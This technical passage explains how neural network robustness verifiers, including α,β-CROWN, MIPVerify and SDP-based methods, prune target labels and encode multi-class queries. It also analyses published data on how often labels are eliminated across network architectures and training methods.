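The procedure that Tjeng and colleagues use for the maximum of the target outputs works this way, with interval arithmetic as the first stage and linear programming as the second. In the four-label example, interval arithmetic puts the target outputs for labels 2, 3 and 4 in [−10, 1], [3, 14] and [0, 8]. Label 2's upper bound of 1 is below label 3's lower bound of 3, so the procedure removes label 2 at the start of the second stage and avoids two linear programs, one for each bound. It still solves four linear programs for labels 3 and 4, but their intervals don't change because they are already exact. Both labels go on to the main solver.

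The second stage fails here because it puts more computation into bounding each output separately. Two linear programs on the differences f_1 − f_3 and f_1 − f_4 would have ruled out both labels. The main solver can compensate because it relaxes all the outputs together, which accounts for how they depend on each other. Tjeng and colleagues report that on one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the solver settled over 95% of the test images without splitting any cases, which they attribute to tight bounds from the earlier stages.

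α,β-CROWN can prune labels by margin. MathWorks documents an option called SolverPruneAfterCrown, which removes "verified labels" after the CROWN pass and before the α-CROWN pass. A target whose margin is positive with the initial slopes then never enters the 100 rounds of optimisation. The option is off by default. One plausible reason is that with ten labels a graphics processor can optimise all nine margins in parallel, so removing a few of them saves little time.

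In a MathWorks example, the verifier ran the CROWN pass without branch and bound on 20 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01. It found adversarial examples for 13 images, proved 4 robust and left 3 undecided. Only those 3 would need a slower method, though the sample is too small for the proportions to mean much.

Guo and colleagues take the labels that interval comparison does not rule out and send them one at a time to a separate tool, in some experiments the complete solver MIPVerify. None of the four tools they used could check a single target label directly, so they had to modify all of them. Because their first stage is weaker than a margin test, it sends some labels to the slow solver unnecessarily, such as 3 and 4 in the example.

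Other verifiers divide the work into stages without dividing it by label. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) first runs a fast incomplete verifier to bound the neurons. It then computes joint constraints on small groups of neurons, typically three to five, and adds them to a linear program. This tightens the relaxation, which can improve the margin bound for every target, but it is not always the best use of the time. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) compares PRIMA with α,β-CROWN on a digit classifier with 500 neurons per layer. PRIMA left 64% of the images undecided with a running time of 117 seconds, while α,β-CROWN left 51% undecided with a running time of 16 seconds.

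### Using a margin bound that fails

A margin bound of zero or less leaves the label undecided, but the formula used to compute it still limits where an adversarial example could be. Zhou and colleagues use such formulas to shrink the region the verifier has to search, a step they call clipping.

The four-label network shows how this works if output 4 is 3.5 higher at every input, so that f_4 = 2p + 3.5. The formula for its margin becomes 3a/2 + b + 2c − 5.5, which can be as low as −0.5. The test fails, although the true minimum is 0.5. An adversarial example against label 4 would have to satisfy

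3a/2 + b + 2c ≤ 5.5.

With b and c at their lowest values, 0 and 1, this allows a to be at most 3.5/1.5, or about 2.33. In the same way, b can be at most 0.5 and c at most 1.25. The box that remains has 1/720 of the original volume. Inside it a − 2b lies between 1 and 2.33, so the neuron p is no longer unstable and equals a − 2b exactly. The margin is then

2(a + c) − (a − 2b) − 3.5 = a + 2b + 2c − 3.5,

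which is at least 0.5. Label 4 drops out without a case split.

Ruling out a label with a positive margin bound is the extreme case of clipping, in which no part of the region remains. A clipped box is valid only for the target label whose margin produced it, because a part of the region that contains no adversarial example for target label 4 may contain one for label 3. The verifier must therefore keep a separate box for each target.

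Zhou and colleagues apply clipping throughout branch and bound, where each split adds constraints. On some problems, it reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. Clipping is fast because the verifier can evaluate its stored formulas on the smaller box instead of computing new ones. For a network with three hidden layers, they report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN.

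### Datasets with a hundred classes or more

A large number of labels directly affects α-CROWN. MathWorks sets a default maximum of 32 target labels for α-CROWN and attributes the limit to GPU memory. The setting's name, SolverMultiClassLabelBatchSize, suggests that the verifier processes larger sets in batches. CIFAR-100's 99 targets would then take four batches, and Tiny ImageNet's 199 would take seven. At 100 iterations per batch, that is up to 400 and 700 rounds of optimisation respectively, in a competition that allots about 100 seconds to each instance.

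If the verifier works in batches, pruning should save time mainly when it reduces the number of batches. A graphics processor handles the labels within a batch in parallel, so reducing 30 targets to 10 may hardly change the running time. Reducing 99 targets to 30 would eliminate three of the four batches. Pruning after the CROWN pass is therefore likely to help most on datasets with many classes, but MATLAB users have to turn this option on themselves.

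The number of labels that remain also affects how many subproblems branch and bound starts with. MathWorks notes that a multiclass problem can start with as many subproblems as there are labels. Each one can then split into many more, so removing a label early with a quickly computed margin bound may avoid a whole tree of subproblems.

The verifier's query stays the same length. CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, a module that prepares networks and queries for α,β-CROWN, writes one clause for each wrong label, stating that the original label's output is at most the wrong label's output. A query for a 200-class network has 199 clauses, even if most of the labels are far from the original one. The clauses allow equality, so a tie counts as a counterexample and a margin bound of exactly zero is not enough to remove a label.

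A separate pruning stage may not be worthwhile when there are few labels. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five outputs, MathWorks reproduces settings from the developers of α,β-CROWN that turn off the initial incomplete verification. The verifier starts with branch and bound and uses plain CROWN to bound the subproblems.

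## Checking the labels that remain: one at a time or all together

The back-end verifier can check the labels that survive pruning in separate queries, one per label, or in a single query that covers them all. With an exact solver and unlimited time, both approaches produce the same result, but their running times can differ greatly. If the solver relaxes the network, one approach may also certify images that the other leaves undecided.

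### One query per label

Guo and colleagues call their version of separate queries eager falsification, because it starts with the label that seems most likely to have an adversarial example. They choose the order by label affinity. For a target label j with certified interval [l_j, u_j],

affinity(j) = u_j − l_y if u_j ≥ l_y, and −∞ otherwise.

This is how far the target's highest possible output lies above the original label's lowest. An affinity of −∞ means that Rule A has already ruled the label out. The algorithm then works as follows:

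1. Compute certified intervals for all outputs and the affinity of every target label.
2. Discard the labels with affinity −∞ and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
3. Ask the back-end verifier whether the network is j-robust for the first label j on the list.
4. If it is, move on to the next label. If it is not, return the adversarial example and stop. If the back-end verifier cannot decide, record this and move on.
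5. At the end of the list, return "robust" if the back-end verifier proved every label, and "unknown" if it left any label undecided.

The algorithm continues after an undecided label because a later label may have an adversarial example, which would show that the classifier is not robust. The algorithm is sound if the back-end verifier is sound, and complete if the back-end verifier is complete.

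In the four-label network, where the original label's lower bound is 4, Rule A removes label 2. Label 3 has an affinity of 14 − 4 = 10 and label 4 has one of 8 − 4 = 4, so the algorithm checks label 3 first.

The most vulnerable label can depend on the size of the perturbation. Sorting the labels by their outputs at the unperturbed input would be simpler, but it would give the same order for every perturbation size. For the handwritten 7 that Guo and colleagues use as an example, the label with the second-highest output is 3, followed by 9. Affinity gives the order 3, 9, 2 at ε = 5 and 9, 2, 3, 5, 0, 8, 1 at ε = 7.

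Since l_y is the same for every target, it affects which labels stay on the list but not their order, so sorting by affinity is the same as sorting by upper bound. This can rank a harmless label first. Suppose the original label's output is s + 1, with s between 0 and 100, and two targets have outputs s and 50. Their affinities are 99 and 49, so the algorithm starts with the first target, whose output never exceeds the original label's. The second target's output does whenever s is below 49. Sorting by margin bound, lowest first, would put the second target first, and the bound would rule out the other.

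### What pruning saves and what ordering saves

If the network is robust at an image, the verifier has to check every remaining label, so the order doesn't change the total work and only pruning reduces the number of queries. If the network is not robust, the verifier can stop at the first adversarial example, so a good order can avoid most of the queries.

Suppose T labels remain and k of them have adversarial examples. A complete back-end verifier that checks the labels in random order needs (T + 1)/(k + 1) queries on average to reach the first of these k. If only one label is vulnerable, the average is five queries for nine labels and 100 for the 199 target labels of Tiny ImageNet, while the best order needs one query. Each query saved would have been a full proof of robustness against some label, which can take much longer than finding an adversarial example.

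Pruning also helps on non-robust images if the labels are checked in a poor order. Removing six of the eight harmless labels in the nine-label case reduces the average from five queries to two. At large ε, neither pruning nor sorting helps much. Few labels can be ruled out, and if every label has an adversarial example, the first query finds one in any order. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that sorting only adds work in that case.

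Guo and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of ordering by using Neurify as the back-end verifier. Neurify already discards labels that the network cannot output, so they attribute their entire speedup with it to the order. This is doubtful, because the speedup was largest for convolutional networks at small perturbations, where most images are robust, and ordering saves no queries on robust images. A few slow non-robust images could still account for the speedup. It could also come from the code they wrote for symbolic intervals after finding Neurify's inefficient on larger networks. Discarding labels with this faster code before calling Neurify would save time even on robust images.

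### Testing whether affinity predicts failure

Guo and colleagues also tested whether labels with higher affinity are more likely to have adversarial examples. They used 100 images of handwritten digits, six networks and several values of ε. Among the images at which a network was not robust, they calculated how often the label at each position in the sorted list had an adversarial example. They searched the two smallest networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For the other four, they used DeepPoly, which is faster but incomplete, and counted only the adversarial examples that were real.

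In most cases the share fell steadily from the first position to the last. The exception was FNN3, a network with five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, at ε = 3, where the label in fourth place had an adversarial example more often than the one in first place. Guo and colleagues attribute this to loose output intervals, which is plausible because FNN3 has more layers than the other two fully connected networks and errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

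The exception could also be due to chance. In another experiment in the same paper, the incomplete verifier DeepZ proved FNN3 robust on 81 of 99 images at ε = 3, so the shares for this case can come from at most 18 images. Some of the cases that fit the prediction are based on even fewer images. DeepZ proved the convolutional network CNN1 robust on 99 of 100 images at both ε = 3 and ε = 5, which leaves at most one non-robust image for each.

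The test supports affinity as a rough guide, but it doesn't compare affinity with the simpler order based on unperturbed outputs, so it doesn't show how much the certified intervals improve the order.

### One query for all the labels

A joint query checks whether the largest of the remaining target outputs can reach or exceed the original label's output. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes a general way to write such queries. Robustness requires every margin to be positive, or equivalently, the smallest margin to be positive. The smallest margin equals minus the maximum of the negated margins, and a max-pooling unit added to the end of the network can compute this maximum. The verifier then only has to minimize the network's single output.

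Tjeng and colleagues write the maximum as part of a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let m be the largest output among the remaining targets, and let u_{−j} be the largest upper bound among the targets other than j. Each target j gets a binary variable δ_j, which selects it as the maximum. The constraints are

m ≥ f_j for every remaining target j,

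m ≤ f_j + (1 − δ_j)(u_{−j} − l_j) for every remaining target j,

and the δ_j add up to 1.

If δ_j = 1, the two inequalities for label j force m to equal f_j. If δ_j = 0, the second inequality has no effect. Its right-hand side is at least u_{−j}, because f_j is at least l_j, and m equals another target's output, so it cannot exceed u_{−j}.

Pruning a label removes one binary variable and two inequalities. Reducing nine targets to three leaves three binary variables and six inequalities. If only one target remains, m is that target's output, and the solver needs no label variables.

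### How a joint query can loosen the relaxation

A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting the binary variables take any value from 0 to 1. The four-label network shows what this can do to the maximum. Interval arithmetic puts output 3 in [3, 14] and output 4 in [0, 8], so the upper limits on m are

m ≤ f_3 + 5(1 − δ_3) and m ≤ f_4 + 14(1 − δ_4).

At the input a = 2, b = 0, c = 1, the relaxation of the unstable neuron allows p = 3, while q = 3. Output 1 is then 9, and outputs 3 and 4 are both 6. But with δ_3 = 5/19 and δ_4 = 14/19, both limits allow m, the relaxed maximum of outputs 3 and 4, to be as high as 9.68. This is greater than output 1, so the relaxation fails to prove robustness, although the separate margin bounds for labels 3 and 4 are both 3.

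Keeping label 2 in the query loosens the relaxation further. Some of the total of 1 can then go to δ_2, which leaves less for δ_3 and δ_4 and raises the limits on m. The lowest margin the relaxation allows drops from −0.68 to −2. Pruning labels can therefore tighten the relaxation of a joint query as well as shorten the query.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, offer a tighter encoding. They point out that Tjeng and colleagues' coefficients pair one output's highest value with another's lowest, as interval comparison does. Their remedy is to bound the difference directly:

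m ≤ f_j + the sum of D_kj · δ_k over the other targets k,

where D_kj is the highest value of f_k − f_j for any values of the last hidden neurons within their intervals. In the example, p lies in [0, 4] and q in [3, 10]. The difference f_4 − f_3 = p − q is at most 1, and f_3 − f_4 = q − p is at most 10. The limits become

m ≤ f_3 + δ_4 and m ≤ f_4 + 10δ_3.

The lowest margin is now 2.09, so the relaxation proves the network robust without any case split. Including label 2 no longer makes a difference.

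| Method | Labels checked | Lowest margin allowed by the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate margin bounds | 3 and 4 | 3 for each label |
| Joint query, Tjeng and colleagues' encoding | 3 and 4 | −0.68 |
| Joint query, Tjeng and colleagues' encoding | 2, 3 and 4 | −2 |
| Joint query, Anderson and colleagues' encoding | 3 and 4 | 2.09 |
| Joint query, Anderson and colleagues' encoding | 2, 3 and 4 | 2.09 |

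The solver can make up for the looser encoding by splitting on the label variables. Setting δ_3 = 1 leaves only the question about label 3, and setting δ_4 = 1 leaves only the one about label 4, so in this example a joint query with one split does the same work as two separate queries. Solvers can also generate constraints that tighten the relaxation.

It is unclear how much the tighter encoding of the maximum over labels speeds up joint queries in practice. Anderson and colleagues tested only a single, randomly chosen target label per image, so they had no maximum to encode. The large speedups they report come from a tighter encoding of the ReLUs.

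### A quadratic model with selector variables

Boyer and colleagues use another form of joint query. They give each target a selector variable β_j and solve

minimise f_y(z) − Σ β_j f_j(z),

where z lies in the perturbation region, each β_j is 0 or 1, and the β_j add up to 1. They prove that the optimal value equals the smallest margin over all targets. The reason is that setting β_j = 1 turns the objective into the margin against label j. Minimising over the selectors therefore picks the label with the smallest margin, and minimising over z finds the input where that margin is lowest. If the optimal value is positive, the network is robust.

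The model is quadratic because it multiplies selectors by outputs. To make it solvable, Boyer and colleagues extend a method that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, developed for one target at a time. Raghunathan and colleagues replace each ReLU z = max(0, s) with three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

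The last condition forces z to be 0 or s, and the first two make it the larger of these. The vector v then lists the number 1, the inputs and the neurons, and the matrix P = vvᵀ contains all products of two entries of v. The quadratic conditions on the neurons become linear conditions on the entries of P. The requirement that P come from a single vector remains difficult, so the relaxation drops it and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw is at least 0 for every vector w. The result is a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle without case splits.

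This relaxation is looser than the linear one for a single ReLU, but it can be tighter for several ReLUs together because P records how they vary jointly. In an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, two inputs between −ε and ε feed two neurons, ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and ReLU(x_1 − x_2). For ε = 1, the sum of the neurons is at most 2. The linear relaxation allows 3, and the semidefinite relaxation allows about 2.41.

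Boyer and colleagues add the selectors to the vector, so the matrix also contains products of selectors and neurons. To keep the problem manageable, they replace the one large matrix with smaller ones that each cover two consecutive layers. They also add constraints that link pairs of targets, such as

β_j f_j ≥ f_k − (1 − β_j) u_k.

If β_j = 1, this constraint requires output j to be at least as high as output k, so the selected label must be the strongest competitor. If β_j = 0, it reduces to f_k ≤ u_k, which is always true.

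When Rule B removes a dominated label, it deletes the label's selector, the selector's row and column in the last matrix, and the constraints that pair the label with other labels. Label pruning can therefore greatly reduce the number of constraints on datasets with many classes. Nine targets form only 36 pairs, but the 99 targets of CIFAR-100 form 4,851, and cutting them to 20 leaves 190.

### Certified images and running times

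Boyer and colleagues compared their joint method, SDP_U, with semidefinite methods that solve one problem per target. They used two handwritten-digit classifiers (9x100 at ε = 0.026 and 9x200 at ε = 0.015) and a CIFAR-100 classifier (ε = 0.001). All three were fully connected networks that they had trained on adversarial examples. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the mean time per image, summed over all targets.

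| Network | SDP_U (joint) | SDP_T (per target) | SDP_T,layer (per target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100 | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s | 41 of 96; 559 s |
| 9x200 | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s | 56 of 100; 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | one image only; 92,776 s | one image only; 72,136 s |

With ten classes, the joint method, SDP_U, has no clear advantage. On 9x100, the per-target method SDP_T,layer certified 16 more images than SDP_U in about a tenth of the time. On 9x200, SDP_U certified 15 more images than either per-target method but took more than five times as long as SDP_T,layer. A fourth method, based on Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation, took even longer, with a mean of 48,817 seconds on 9x200. It was run on only 30 images per network.

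The higher certification rate on 9x200 cannot come from combining the labels alone. If both approaches relax the network in the same way, the joint bound is never higher than the lowest per-target bound, because the solution for the target with that bound, with its selector set to 1, is also a solution of the joint relaxation with the same value. Other differences between the methods must have helped SDP_U. One is that it used 60% of a family of extra constraints on this network, whereas SDP_T used 10%. Boyer and colleagues say that combining the classes made it practical to use more of these constraints, because SDP_T has to solve up to nine problems per image and each added constraint slows down all of them.

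The poor result on 9x100 has more than one possible cause too. SDP_U also removes neurons that are active throughout the region, which saves time but replaces some exact equations with looser inequalities. In a test on ten images, Boyer and colleagues found that removing these neurons lowered SDP_U's certification rate on 9x100 more than it lowered the rates of the per-target methods.

On CIFAR-100, SDP_U took 2,091 seconds per image. On the one image Boyer and colleagues tried, SDP_T took 44 times as long and SDP_T,layer 34 times as long. They write that the time of SDP_T,layer grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it should grow only in proportion to that number, because the method solves one problem per target. Their times for SDP_T fit proportional growth better, at about 1,350 seconds per target on 9x200 and 940 on CIFAR-100.

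If SDP_T,layer solved all 99 problems on the CIFAR-100 image, each took about 730 seconds. If a quick margin test left only two targets, the total would fall to about 1,460 seconds, less than SDP_U's mean time. Three targets would take about 2,190 seconds, slightly more than that mean. This comparison is rough because it relies on one image, but it suggests that the joint method's advantage depends on how many labels remain after the quick tests.

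The CIFAR-100 result is also limited because the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly and the perturbation was small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale. The running time of 2,091 seconds per image is about 20 times as long as the 2026 verification competition allowed for a CIFAR-100 instance.

In a separate experiment, Boyer and colleagues varied the number of classes more directly. They merged three image collections (EMNIST Balanced, KMNIST and FashionMNIST) into a 67-class dataset and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of the classes. They tested one image per class at ε = 0.01. SDP_T's running time rose steeply with the number of classes, while SDP_U's stayed roughly stable.

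### Parallel runs, early stopping and shared work

Separate queries are easy to run in parallel, as Guo and colleagues note, because none depends on the result of another. With one processor per label, all the queries start at once and their order no longer matters. The verifier can cancel the rest as soon as one query finds an adversarial example. On a robust image, it has to wait for the slowest query. Pruning easy labels frees processors but may not give an earlier answer, because the slowest query is likely to be for a label that the quick tests could not remove.

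Both approaches can stop at the first adversarial example. If time runs out, separate queries still give a list of the labels already ruled out, so a later run can skip them. A joint query may give only a lower bound on the smallest margin, and if that bound is negative, it does not identify which labels are safe.

A joint search can save work when the same case splits help with several labels. Suppose two labels each require splitting on ten ReLUs. Two separate searches end with 2 · 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases. If both labels require splits on the same ten ReLUs, a joint search can settle both in 1,024 cases. But if the ReLUs are different, a joint search that splits on all twenty may end with 2²⁰ cases, over a million. A solver with label variables can avoid this by splitting on the label first, which separates the two searches.

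α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches: it takes a single query but, as MathWorks notes, can start branch and bound with one subproblem per label, and these subproblems share the initial bounds on the hidden neurons.

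## How often labels are ruled out across architectures

Tjeng and colleagues counted the labels their verifier ruled out, which few others have done. For eleven combinations of network and ε, they list the average number of labels that interval comparison removed per image. The averages range from 0 to 7.06, out of nine target labels for each handwritten digit or CIFAR-10 image.

The networks differ mainly in how they were trained. Two of the training methods are certified, meaning they adjust the weights to lower a proven upper limit on the worst error in the perturbation region. One computes this limit with a linear relaxation ("LP" in the table) and the other with a semidefinite relaxation ("SDP"). Adversarial training uses perturbed images found by an attack, without a proven limit on the error.

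| Network | Training | ε | Labels removed (of 9) | Unstable ReLUs | Images proved robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 6.87 | 312 of 48,064 (0.6%) | 97.3% | 46.3 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 6.57 | 121 of 4,804 (2.5%) | 95.6% | 3.5 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | LP | 0.2 | 5.84 | 116 of 4,804 (2.4%) | 89.3% | 7.3 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | LP | 0.3 | 5.43 | 576 of 48,064 (1.2%) | 75.8% | 98.8 s |
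| Digits, small convolutional | LP | 0.3 | 4.57 | 151 of 4,804 (3.1%) | 74.2% | 5.1 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | LP | 0.4 | 2.67 | 173 of 4,804 (3.6%) | 51.0% | 5.1 s |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 200 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.77 | 55 of 400 (13.8%) | 90.3% | 3.7 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.14 | 546 of 4,804 (11.4%) | 92.8% | 135.7 s |
| Digits, one hidden layer of 500 | SDP | 0.1 | 0.00 | 298 of 500 (59.5%) | 69.2% | 312.4 s |
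| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP | 2/255 | 7.06 | 371 of 6,244 (5.9%) | 49.8% | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | LP | 8/255 | 6.94 | 1,906 of 107,496 (1.8%) | 22.4% | 15.2 s |

The share of images proved robust is calculated over the whole test set, and images that the network misclassifies without perturbation count as failures. It is unclear from the tables whether the averages for labels include those images. This uncertainty matters most for the residual network, which misclassifies 72.9% of the test set.

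The maximum may also be lower than nine, because Rule B always keeps one target and so can remove at most eight labels on its own. An average of 7.06 would then be close to the limit. The counts also depend on the bounds, and a verifier that used interval arithmetic without linear programming would probably remove fewer labels.

Other papers that use the same rules report few numbers to compare with these. Guo and colleagues write that their method rules out more labels at small ε and on adversarially trained networks, but they give counts only for the single handwritten 7 described earlier. Wan and colleagues give no counts, and Boyer and colleagues report no elimination rate by architecture, depth or ε.

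### Interval width and the gap between outputs

To tell whether interval comparison keeps a label because it is a real threat or because the intervals are too wide, let m_j be the original label's true smallest lead over target j in the perturbation region. Comparing intervals loses an amount D_j of this lead by pairing extremes from different inputs, and a further amount R_j because the certified bounds may lie outside the true output ranges. The comparison therefore gives

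l_y − u_j = m_j − D_j − R_j,

and Rule A removes label j exactly when m_j > D_j + R_j.

The four-label network from earlier sections has these values:

| Label | True lead m | Loss from separate extremes D | Loss from loose bounds R | l_y − u_j | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | removed |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 2 | −10 | kept |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −4 | kept |

Most of the loss for labels 3 and 4 comes from D, which a margin bound avoids.

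The width of an interval does not by itself determine whether the test removes a label. Doubling every weight and constant in the last layer doubles the width of every interval, but it also doubles the leads, so the test removes the same labels.

Interval comparison removed practically no targets on any image for the SDP-trained network, although Tjeng and colleagues proved the network robust on 69.2% of the test images. A perfect test would have removed all nine targets on each of those images. The network's developers had trained it to do well under semidefinite bounds, whereas the verifier used interval arithmetic and linear programming. Tjeng and colleagues note that incomplete verifiers give weak bounds on networks not optimised for them, and that explanation fits here.

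*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents networks whose robustness can be proved by hand. In one family, the original label's output is always 0 and every target's highest output is exactly −γ, for a chosen positive number γ. The lead is then γ, and D is zero because the original label's output is constant. Rule A removes a target exactly when the bounds overestimate its highest output by less than γ, so any failure to remove a target is due to loose bounds. The verifiers tested on this family slowed down or timed out as interval bounds became looser, even though the networks were otherwise simple.

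They also measure how loose interval arithmetic is on existing benchmarks by dividing the loss by the smallest margin they could find through sampling. This ratio was at least 200,000 on the last 16 problems of one digit-classification benchmark. Interval arithmetic could prove almost nothing about margins on such networks, however robust the networks are.

### Perturbation size, training and depth

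On the small convolutional digit network with LP training, the average number of labels removed falls from 6.57 at ε = 0.1 to 5.84 at 0.2, 4.57 at 0.3 and 2.67 at 0.4. A larger region can only reduce the true lead, and it usually increases both losses. However, each average comes from a separate network, trained for the ε at which the verifier tested it.

A single network would probably lose its advantage faster once ε exceeded the value used in training. When Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for the small network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. They did not count removed labels in this experiment, but the extra relaxation error would tend to widen the output intervals. The only counts of removed labels for a fixed network are for the handwritten 7, and these also fall as ε grows.

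Training for larger perturbations also reduces accuracy. The network trained for ε = 0.1 misclassifies 1.9% of unperturbed test images, and the one trained for ε = 0.4 misclassifies 26.1%.

The effect of the training method is clearest at ε = 0.1, where two networks have the same small convolutional architecture. The verifier removed 6.57 labels per image from the LP-trained network and 3.14 from the adversarially trained one, yet it proved a similar share of images robust, 95.6% and 92.8%. The adversarially trained network therefore has nearly as many images on which all nine targets are harmless, but interval comparison rules out far fewer of those targets. Unlike adversarial training, certified training directly optimises for tight bounds. The true leads may also differ in size between the two networks, which the share of robust images doesn't measure.

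The six LP-trained digit networks rank in the same order by number of labels removed as by share of robust images. This pattern does not hold when networks trained in other ways are included. The share of robust images is over 40 percentage points higher for the adversarially trained convolutional network than for the LP-trained one at ε = 0.4, but only 0.47 more labels are removed.

The verifier did not remove fewer labels from deeper networks, even though accumulating errors should make their intervals wider. It removed more labels from the large convolutional network, which has six hidden layers, than from the small one, which has three, at both values of ε where they can be compared. It removed none from the SDP-trained network, which has only one hidden layer. Evidently, certified training can keep bounds tight through many layers, while even a shallow network can have very loose bounds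 if it was trained for a different kind of bound.

Depth seems to matter more on networks without robust training. At ε = 1, in the units of Wan and colleagues, MIPVerify proved two such networks robust on every image they classified correctly, so every target label could in principle have been ruled out. But screening and splitting by label cut verification time by 94% on the network with two hidden layers and by only 28% on the one with five, which suggests that screening failed to rule out many more labels on the deeper network.

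Wan and colleagues say that savings shrink at larger ε and on larger networks because more labels have adversarial examples. That cannot explain the difference at ε = 1, where no labels had adversarial examples, and loose intervals are the likelier cause.

### Residual networks, transformers and larger sets of labels

The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs has the only count for a residual network, one in which some connections skip layers. An average of 6.94 labels per image were ruled out, almost as many as for the much smaller CIFAR-10 network, even though the perturbation was four times as large. The residual network classifies only 27% of the test images correctly, so this rate may not be typical of accurate residual networks. There seem to be no published counts from 2025 or 2026 for residual networks, none for transformers, and none from any year for datasets with 100 or more classes.

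*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a verifier that first computes margins with interval arithmetic and CROWN. On two large datasets, Tiny ImageNet and a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, it drops every label whose margin is already positive before starting branch and bound. The description of this step doesn't include the number of labels dropped.

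Dropping the ruled-out labels makes the joint query smaller, because this verifier computes the smallest margin with extra ReLUs at the end of the network. The minimum of two numbers a and b is a − max(0, a − b), which takes at least one ReLU. Tiny ImageNet has 199 margins, so the verifier needs 198 such comparisons, but only 19 if 20 margins remain. Each remaining label can therefore add an unstable ReLU.

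Whether a network can be verified again depends on how it was trained. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes how the organisers of a benchmark trained residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Networks trained only with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training, were inaccurate but easy to verify with interval arithmetic, while those trained only with adversarial training were "unverifiable". The organisers therefore used a mixture of methods.

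If interval arithmetic verifies an image, the test has ruled out all 99 or 199 targets, so the elimination rate is 100%. We learn much less from an image that no method verifies. Its elimination rate is not necessarily 0%, because one remaining label is enough to prevent a proof, even if a quick test has ruled out the other 198.

Counting ruled-out labels on the benchmark would also give a biased rate. Its organisers wanted difficult problems, so they left out every image that plain CROWN could verify, and a margin test removes every target on exactly those images. According to Ladner and colleagues, the Tiny ImageNet benchmark in the 2026 competition, which uses a network with 17 convolutional layers, has a similar filter.

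Troxell and colleagues include 35 problems built from attention modules, the main component of transformers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. The results do not include the number of labels removed, and that number might not carry over to ordinary classifiers. In several of the constructions for other architectures, every wrong label has a constant output of 0, so comparison with the original label must remove all of them or none.

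If the residual network's rate of 77% on ten classes held for larger datasets, about 23 of CIFAR-100's 99 targets would remain, and about 46 of Tiny ImageNet's 199. With MATLAB's default batches of 32 labels, α-CROWN would need one batch for CIFAR-100 and two for Tiny ImageNet. But the rate could rise, because many of the extra classes may be far from the original label, or fall, because large datasets also contain groups of similar classes, such as breeds of dog, whose outputs may stay close together.

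### Fewer labels or fewer unstable neurons?

Tjeng and colleagues conclude from five of the digit networks, all tested at ε = 0.1, that verification time falls as more labels are eliminated and rises with the number of unstable ReLUs. The conclusion about eliminated labels is much weaker when the other six rows of the table are included.

For the five networks, the rank correlation between labels removed and mean time is −0.7, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). With so few networks, nearly a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. For all eleven rows, the correlation is only −0.15. The correlation between unstable ReLUs and time is more consistent, at 0.6 for the five networks and 0.67 for all eleven rows.

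Ruling out labels may still have a separate effect on verification time. Adjusting for the number of unstable ReLUs changes the correlation between ruled-out labels and time from −0.15 to −0.45. This is the expected direction, but with eleven rows it could easily be chance. The rows are also not independent, since six share one basic architecture.

Across the eleven rows, the correlation between labels removed and the share of unstable ReLUs is −0.57. The two are hard to separate because tight bounds stabilise more ReLUs, which narrows the output intervals and rules out more labels.

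Of the two small convolutional networks at ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long to verify as the LP-trained one. It had more labels left (5.86 compared with 2.43) and more unstable ReLUs (546 compared with 121). If verification time grew in proportion to the number of labels left, the labels would account for only a factor of 2.4, and most of the difference would have another source, probably the additional unstable ReLUs.

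Other pairs of rows give conflicting evidence about how much ruling out labels affects verification time. When ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the small LP-trained network has about the same number of unstable ReLUs, but fewer labels are ruled out and the time doubles, as one would expect if ruling out labels mattered a great deal. But when ε rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the time falls from 7.3 to 5.1 seconds, even though the number of labels left doubles and the number of unstable ReLUs rises by half. At ε = 0.4, nearly half the test images are misclassified or have an adversarial example, and the solver may settle many of them quickly.

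If few labels are ruled out on the hardest images, the average over all images overstates how much pruning helps on them. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, the solver settled at least half of the images without splitting any cases, but it had to solve at least 3,529 linear programs for each of the hardest 5%. Those few images account for much of the mean time.

On the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1, computing bounds took 3.44 of the verifier's 3.52 seconds per image and solving the main problem took 0.08, so there was little solving time to save. If keeping all nine labels had lengthened the solving time in proportion, the total would have risen to only about 3.7 seconds.

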